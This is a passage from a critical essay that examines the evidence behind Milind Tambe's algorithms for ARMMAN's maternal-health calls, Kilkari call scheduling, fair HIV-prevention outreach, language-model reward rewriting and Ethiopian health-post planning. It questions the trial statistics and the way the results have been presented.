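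This is the best evidence in the project that the choice of algorithm matters. It also casts more doubt on the first trial, because the two-stage approach apparently achieved 32% there but only 10% with balanced groups. But health workers called 60% of the women in each treated group in the second trial, compared with 20% in the first, which left the algorithm less room to be selective. The second trial also had no rotation group, so it can't show how much either method improves on a simple list.

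### The wrong significance test

After the first paper came out, a statistician told Tambe that its significance test was wrong. Tambe said at the World Bank that the error was at least "in the correct direction", because it made the results look less certain than they were. His group asked Harvard's statistics department for help, but the statisticians didn't have a ready answer either.

In an ordinary drug trial, one patient's treatment does not depend on who else enrols. In these trials the number of calls is fixed, so adding one woman with a high Whittle index means another loses her call. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) explains that each group therefore provides only one independent sample of how well a method works, however many women it contains. Women who would be treated the same way under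 every method add further noise.

Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, offer a partial solution. They also run the algorithm on the control group, without making any calls, to see whom it would have selected. They then compare those women with the women selected for calls in the treated group. In their experiments, leaving out everyone else usually cut the margin of error by more than half.

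When researchers reanalysed the 9,000-woman trial, they could not establish an average benefit for the two-stage method, and the result for decision-focused learning was borderline. Decision-focused learning did show a clear benefit for women called in the early weeks, whom the algorithm had ranked highest, and that benefit seemed to last over 25 weeks of follow-up. This supports the idea that a few well-chosen calls help, and that the benefit shrinks as ARMMAN works further down the list.

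Tambe told the World Bank in 2025 that the analysis of such trials remained an open problem. Earlier in the same talk he had been less cautious, saying his group had eventually shown the results to be statistically significant.

### SAHELI's reach

ARMMAN began using the system in April 2022 under the name SAHELI, Hindi for a female friend. Each week it produced a list and sent it to health workers through a phone app. SAHELI had served 350,000 mothers by 2024, but they cannot all have received a call, because that would take almost seven years at 1,000 calls a week. Most were presumably just in the pool from which the system chose. Verma and colleagues date the end of the research project to summer 2025.

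In his slides, Tambe credits the deployed system with a 30% cut in drop-offs and a 130% increase in the content heard by the least engaged quarter of listeners. The slides show no comparison group for the second figure. The first closely matches the trial results and has the same ambiguity about what "drop-offs" means.

A survey of 500 women who received calls suggests why the calls might work. The reasons listed in Tambe's 2022 slides include learning more about mMitra, correcting the expected delivery date and changing the time of the recorded calls. ARMMAN's research director also found that the system often selected women in exceptional difficulty, such as those who had miscarried, although nobody had designed it to do so. Staff could then arrange counselling for them.

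### Did the calls improve health?

Listening to messages is useful only if it changes what women know or do. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure whether it did among women who enrolled in late 2023. Tambe's slides give the study's size as 21,871, but that counts the women who registered in two of its three cohorts. Only 1,551 women across all three cohorts answered the survey, of whom 701 had received a service call and 850 had not. The standard errors imply that the main comparison, which covers the first two cohorts, had roughly 500 women per group.

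The researchers matched women with similar Whittle indices, and the interviewers did not know which women had received a call. Dasgupta and colleagues highlight three questions.

| Survey question | Control group | Women who received a call | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Gave the "correct" birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

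Dasgupta and colleagues call all three improvements statistically significant, but the iron result misses the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. They also list results for 22 questions, so about one would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if the calls had no effect. The simplest correction for this would require a *p*-value below about 0.002, and none of the three results meets it. The third cohort showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that its women were already listening more, which is reasonable, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

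Tambe wrongly presents the birth-weight result as a measure of whether mothers knew their baby's weight. In both groups, 99% of women said they knew it. The scoring gave credit only for an answer of 2.5 or more, evidently in kilograms, which is the usual cut-off for low birth weight. A mother who correctly remembered that her baby weighed 2.3 kilograms would get no credit. The difference between the groups could reflect heavier babies or chance, but it is not evidence of better knowledge.

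Matching also can't remove an important difference between the groups. The treated group included only the roughly 77% of selected women who had answered the service call, while the control group had no such filter. Women who answer a call from a health worker may have more reliable access to a phone, more free time or more interest in health advice, and any of these could affect whether they take supplements. Two women can have the same Whittle index and still differ in these ways.

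An earlier study by some of the same researchers had included the women who did not answer, and it could not establish a significant effect. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that including these women diluted the effect of the calls. It did, but it also preserved the fairness of the random assignment. A better approach would be to survey everyone selected in both groups and then estimate the effect on those who answered.

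Even if the calcium result is real, it shows the benefit of a call over no call. The study had no group whose calls followed a simple rotation, so it provides little evidence about whether AI caused the benefit.

### Choosing when to call in Kilkari

Kilkari is the Indian government's national version of the same idea, and ARMMAN helps run it. It sends 72 weekly messages, starting in the second trimester of pregnancy. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) reports that about 23% of women are not reached even after nine attempts. Kilkari automatically removes women who listen to less than a quarter of the messages for six weeks in a row. In the state of Odisha, more than half of the women who enrolled in January 2022 were no longer enrolled within six months.

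Kilkari has no call centre to persuade women to listen, so Tambe's group tried to schedule the recorded calls for times when women were more likely to answer. The researchers knew only whether the women had answered previous calls, not their age, income or education. They used a collaborative bandit, an algorithm that estimates how likely each mother is to answer in each time slot. If two women have answered at similar times, it uses one woman's responses to estimate when to call the other. It also tests some less promising slots in case its estimates are wrong.

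*Learning to Call* (Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an algorithm that chooses call times, conducted in two districts of Odisha with 6,490 women in the treated group and 6,416 in the control group. Everyone first received calls at random times for three weeks, and then the algorithm chose the times for the treated group for two weeks. During those two weeks, the treated group answered 46.3% of call attempts, compared with 44.8% in the control group. The difference was statistically significant but only 1.5 percentage points, and the treated group had already been half a point ahead before the algorithm began choosing its call times.

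Tambe usually cites larger figures. The researchers excluded roughly the 41% of women who answered most often and the 7% who answered least, almost all of whom always or never answered. Among the rest, the answer rate was 37.6% with the algorithm and 35.6% without it, a relative gain of about 6%. In the best of seven time slots, the gain was about 12%. Only two slots showed a significant improvement on their own.

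The researchers had reason to look separately at women whose answering varied, but they sorted the women by how they behaved during the test itself. The algorithm could have affected who ended up in this middle group, so the comparison lacks the full protection of random assignment. The result for all women is more reliable. In his 2026 slides, Tambe goes further and calls the 12% an increase in "call listenership", although it measures answered calls in one time slot, and a woman can answer and hang up without listening.

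The scale of any future benefit is also unclear. Tambe told the World Bank in 2025 that Kilkari had 10 million mothers enrolled at a time, but his March 2026 slides list 3.5 million. Dasgupta and colleagues refer to more than 10 million "registered" mothers, so the larger figure may include women whom Kilkari no longer calls. In 2025, Tambe planned to test the algorithm in Andhra Pradesh and Assam before any national deployment. Those trials would be more informative if they ran long enough to show whether better timing keeps women enrolled.

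## Preventing harm and deciding who sets the goal

Once SAHELI puts a mother on ARMMAN's weekly call list, a health worker phones her and decides what to say. Tambe calls this division of labour "tech plus touch". He has worked this way since the Los Angeles airport project, where the software picked which road officers should watch but not which car they should stop. At the World Bank in 2025, he said the AI should do only what it is capable of doing.

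An audience member asked whether health workers could phone the women at highest risk while chatbots dealt with everyone else. Tambe was wary because ARMMAN's callers talk to isolated women from low-income families, who may reveal domestic abuse. He said having a chatbot in that conversation would be "a huge ethical problem", though he did not rule it out. He saw less risk in a chatbot that answers health workers' questions, for example during training, and in language models that write code for projects like his.

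His caution makes sense, but most women would otherwise get no conversation, so a chatbot usually wouldn't be replacing a health worker. It could still be worse than no conversation if it mishandled a disclosure of abuse or if the wrong person answered the phone. Tambe has said that the number ARMMAN has on file is sometimes the husband's.

Tech plus touch also does not help a woman who never appears on the list, because a health worker can notice that a woman sounds frightened only after the system has selected her.

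### Side effects of calls and patrols

At the 2021 ADM+S lecture, a listener told Tambe that a call urging her to stay in a programme would make her leave it. He replied that ARMMAN's callers are trained and that the calls often solve practical problems, such as a badly timed message. Some women have lost a baby, and a call lets ARMMAN stop the automated messages that keep reminding them of the loss. But he conceded that his group had not modelled annoyance, and said he should ask ARMMAN about it.

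The restless bandit could deal with part of this. If, in past records, a certain kind of woman listened less after a call, her Whittle index would be negative and she would go to the bottom of the list. But *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) describes ARMMAN's estimates of how women respond to calls as noisy, because health workers call so few women. The model also can't detect a woman who resents the call but keeps listening, because it counts her as a success.

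An audience member at the World Bank raised a similar worry about poaching. Rangers can remove thousands of snares, but the poachers are still there. If fewer animals reach the market, prices may rise and draw in more poachers.

Tambe agreed that conservation has to address supply, transport and demand, and that poachers need other ways to earn a living. An ecologist visiting his lab was thinking about these questions, but Tambe admitted that his own group had not really engaged with them. It had focused on stopping the killing, because little else can be done once the animals are gone.

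That is a fair way to divide the work if somebody else does the rest. But the field trials counted snares, not poachers or prices, so they can't show whether the objection is right. Tambe said he takes guidance from conservation organisations and governments. People who live beside a park and hunt in it are not the ones asking for the software, and they may see the problem differently.

### What a fairness check can miss

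Another questioner asked whether Tambe had found bias in his algorithms. Tambe said ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, so his team compares who gets service calls by income, education and other social and economic indicators. He said these checks had shown that the algorithms "are not biased in particular ways".

Suppose 100 poorer women and 100 better-off women are enrolled, and half of each group belongs to a minority community. The system selects ten women from each income group, none of them from the minority. A check by income would show an equal selection rate of 10% in both groups and miss the minority's exclusion.

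Even when groups receive equal numbers of calls, the calls may help one group more than another. Checks of enrolled women also cannot detect unfairness towards women who never enrolled, perhaps because they have no phone.

Leaving out caste and religion does protect women, since nobody can leak or misuse information that ARMMAN doesn't hold. Tambe's group takes other precautions. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used anonymised records of 7,668 mothers with the approval of ARMMAN's ethics board. When Tambe shows audiences a friendship network from a homeless shelter, each young person appears only as a number.

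Privacy and fairness conflict here, because checking whether the system neglects a group requires knowing who belongs to it. ARMMAN could ask a small sample of willing women about their caste and religion, and keep their answers separate from the database the algorithm uses.

### Who hears about HIV prevention

An algorithm that chooses peer leaders to inform as many people as possible can be unfair, because it will favour large, well-connected groups, where each leader reaches more people. In *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization*, Tsang, Wilder and colleagues (2019) tested standard methods on real friendship networks from HIV prevention work with homeless youth and found that these methods often neglected smaller groups.

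Their first remedy is to choose the leaders that maximise the share reached in the worst-off group. This is simple, but if one group has few friendships, the algorithm may use most of the leaders on that group and reach few extra people. Their second remedy guarantees each group a minimum. If a group makes up 20% of the network and there are ten leaders, its fair share is two. The algorithm must reach at least as many of the group's members as two leaders could reach using only friendships within the group, so a poorly connected group gets a weaker guarantee.

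Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Influence Maximization*, replace these fixed rules with an adjustable one. They score each possible set of leaders as follows:

*W* = Σ *N* × *u*^α / α

For each group, *N* is its size and *u* is the share of its members who get the message. When α is 0, the formula uses the logarithm of *u* instead. Lower values of α mean a stronger aversion to inequality. In this invented example, a network has one group of 80 people and another of 20.

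| Set of leaders | Reached in the larger group | Reached in the smaller group | Total reached | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 (75%) | 2 (10%) | 62 | α = 1 |
| B | 56 (70%) | 5 (25%) | 61 | α = 0 |
| C | 44 (55%) | 10 (50%) | 54 | α = −1 |

B informs almost as many people in total as A, while C informs eight fewer. C would also be the choice under the rule that helps the worst-off group most.

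Real trade-offs can be steeper. Rahmattalabi and colleagues studied how to spread landslide warnings in Sitka, Alaska. Depending on α, which sets the aversion to inequality, the gap between the best- and worst-informed groups ranged from 4%, with a 36% loss of total reach, to 26%, with a 5% loss. They also found that a stronger aversion to inequality can widen the gap, because messages spread from one group to another. In his 2022 slides, Tambe leaves the choice of α to the policymaker.

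Tambe said in 2021 that his group had checked its HIV networks and found that information reached racial groups and genders roughly equally. But Tsang, Tambe and colleagues had found serious disparities in networks of the same kind, and Tambe acknowledged that other networks could produce them. The remedies also require researchers to know the whole network and everyone's group, whereas CHANGE, the system used in the HIV trial, samples only a small part of the network. Tambe called fairness under those conditions an open problem.

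### Need or benefit?

The economist who responded to Tambe's World Bank talk asked whether help should go to the people most likely to respond or to those most in need. Tambe said that computer scientists know how to build algorithms to a specification but are not experts in deciding what it should be, and that "somebody has to set the right objective function for us."

Tambe is right that a computer scientist at Harvard has no special authority to decide which mothers in Mumbai deserve a call. ARMMAN has a much better claim because it knows the women and runs the programme, and its stated aim is to get them to listen. But the women themselves might care more about reaching a doctor, or about being left alone, than about hearing another message.

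The answer also understates how much the researchers have already decided. Their model gives one point for each week a woman listens, however dangerous her pregnancy is, and it passes over women who are hard to persuade. These choices are reasonable and make the problem solvable, but in making them the researchers have largely chosen to prioritise benefit over need.

Tambe blurred the distinction between need and expected benefit in the same talk, when he said the system calls "whoever needs it the most" according to the Whittle index. The index ranks women by expected benefit.

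It would be better if researchers worked out what each objective would mean in practice and ARMMAN chose between them. For example, ARMMAN might consider reserving 200 of its 1,000 weekly calls for women in the greatest need. The researchers could estimate how much this would reduce listening and which women would lose their calls, and ARMMAN could discuss the options with mothers before choosing. Behari and colleagues move in this direction by calling for participatory design, more democratic criteria and a right for beneficiaries to refuse help.

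### Stating a priority in words

A nonprofit that knows what it wants may still need Tambe's permission in practice, because he and his students are the ones who can change the code. He has said since at least 2021 that researchers should avoid being "gatekeepers" to this technology. The decision-language model of Behari and colleagues is his group's attempt to let nonprofits change the goal themselves.

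It works by rewriting the reward function, the piece of code that gives points for each outcome:

1. Someone types a priority, such as helping low-income mothers. The language model, Google's Gemini Pro, also receives a list of what ARMMAN knows about each woman.
2. The language model writes several possible reward functions. One might double the points when a low-income mother listens, and another might add 20%.
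3. For each of them, a computer trains a calling policy and simulates which groups of women would end up listening.
4. The language model compares the results with the request, picks the best reward function and uses it as a starting point for the next round.

Behari and colleagues tested 16 requests. They wrote their own reward function for each one and scored results on a scale where that function earned 1 and calling women at random earned 0. The language model averaged 0.93 after revising its work and 0.87 without revision, compared with 0.57 for ARMMAN's existing goal of treating everyone's listening equally. The model scored at least 0.9 on 11 of the requests.

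These scores are good, but they measure how closely the language model matched the researchers' reading of each request, which may not be what a health worker meant. One request was to favour older mothers. The researchers' version gave 2.1 points for a week of listening by a mother in the oldest age group and 0.1 for a week by anyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. In the published example, the language model's version gave 1.2 points and 1 point. Both versions favour older mothers, and the request did not specify by how much.

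The language model also often used the wrong characteristics. In half of the tasks, at least 46% of those it used were absent from the researchers' version. It could still score well because characteristics can be correlated. If older women tend to have less schooling, favouring women with less schooling will help many older women, but it will also shift calls towards younger women whom nobody asked to favour.

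The language model chose characteristics least well when asked to help "technically challenged" mothers, by which the researchers meant women who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. It first included women who could not read and those who took calls in the evening. After revision, it chose women who used their husband's phone and had also enrolled through certain organisations.

Gemini Pro is an old model by now, and newer ones would probably write better code, but better code wouldn't clarify what a health worker means by "technically challenged". The system needs to prompt the user to explain the term, or at least show which women would gain and lose calls. Behari and colleagues do recommend that health experts monitor these results.

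They tested everything in simulation and in English. Tambe said in 2025 that the tool worked acceptably in Hindi but less well in some other Indian languages. This is a serious limitation because the tool is meant to give local organisations more control.

### When two priorities conflict

Requests to favour more than one group are harder to meet. If ARMMAN wants to favour both low-income and older women, more calls to one group may leave fewer for the other. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues found that the decision-language model sometimes strongly favoured one group and even harmed the other. A request to help low-income women could also take support away from highly educated women, whom the request did not mention.

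In their solution, the language model writes 20 reward functions but doesn't make the final choice. A separate program scores each function on every part of the request, and the user picks a rule for combining the scores. If one function scores 30 and 2 for the two groups and another scores 12 and 11, adding the scores selects the first, while choosing the function with the highest minimum score selects the second.

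The user can also ask for as little change as possible among groups outside the request. The table shows results from simulations based on ARMMAN's data. A lower number in the last column means fewer side effects.

| Method | Combined gain for the favoured groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-language model, priorities only | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Decision-language model, also told to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.276 |
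| New method, priorities only | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| New method, with side effects scored | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Telling the original model to avoid side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the benefit to the favoured groups. Scoring the side effects separately worked much better. However, ARMMAN had too few call records to estimate the effects of calls reliably, so the researchers simulated them. The results are good evidence about how to choose between reward functions, but not about which mothers would benefit.

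With the new method, someone at ARMMAN also has to make the ethical choice explicitly, deciding whether to maximise the total gain or protect the group that gains less. Previously, they could leave that decision to the language model by accident.

### Health posts in Ethiopia

By March 2026, Tambe was calling this problem the "human-AI alignment gap", the difference between the goal an algorithm optimises and what its users want. In slides from that month, he described the remedy as "Vibe Coding for Non-Profits". His examples include requests that ARMMAN "slightly prioritize late shift workers" and that it prioritise "technologically challenged" mothers. The second is close to wording the decision-language model had misinterpreted.

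His other example comes from Ethiopia, where the health ministry plans to build or upgrade more than 2,000 health posts so they can offer services such as childbirth care. In *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia*, Choo, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) put the cost at $300,000 to $400,000 per post, excluding staff and equipment. At the time, 260 were open and 183 were under construction. The ministry can afford only some of the rest each year and doesn't know its future budgets.

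Choo and colleagues built a planning tool, HARP, to bring as many people as possible within two hours' walk of a post. Planners can also set the share of posts each district should receive. If a district is due 20% of the posts but has only one of the first ten, it has half its target. Each year, HARP keeps the district furthest behind as close to its target as possible. It can also start from local experts' plan and improve on it. Choo and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept, not official recommendations.

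HARP needs numerical priorities, but officials often express them in words, such as a wish to favour remote districts. In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore added a language model. An ordinary algorithm first chooses the sites that cover the most people. The language model reads the experts' advice and moves up to two posts between districts, and the algorithm then finds the best sites within the new allocation. The process repeats several times.

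To stop the advice from ruining the plan, planners can set two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *a*, is the share of posts that must do well on coverage. The second, *b*, is how close each of those posts must come to the best available site. The final plan is then certain to cover at least this fraction of the people that the best possible plan would cover:

1 − *e*^(−*ab*)

If both numbers are 1, the guarantee is 63%. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, it falls to 39%. Trabelsi and colleagues report that their plans met the guarantee in all three regions they studied, but any plan would have met it, because they set *a* to 0 in that experiment, which makes the guarantee 0%.

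The plans covered fewer people as they followed the advice more closely. Trabelsi and colleagues justify this loss by the extra knowledge that human experts provide, such as which districts have the poorest health. That would be a good reason to accept lower coverage, but in these experiments Gemini, rather than human experts, wrote all 20 pieces of advice and the formula that scored how well each plan followed them. The study shows that a language model can follow another model's instructions with some loss of coverage. It does not show whether Ethiopian planners would prefer the resulting plans.

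Two health ministry officials co-wrote the HARP paper, so Tambe's group already knows people who could supply real advice and judge the plans.
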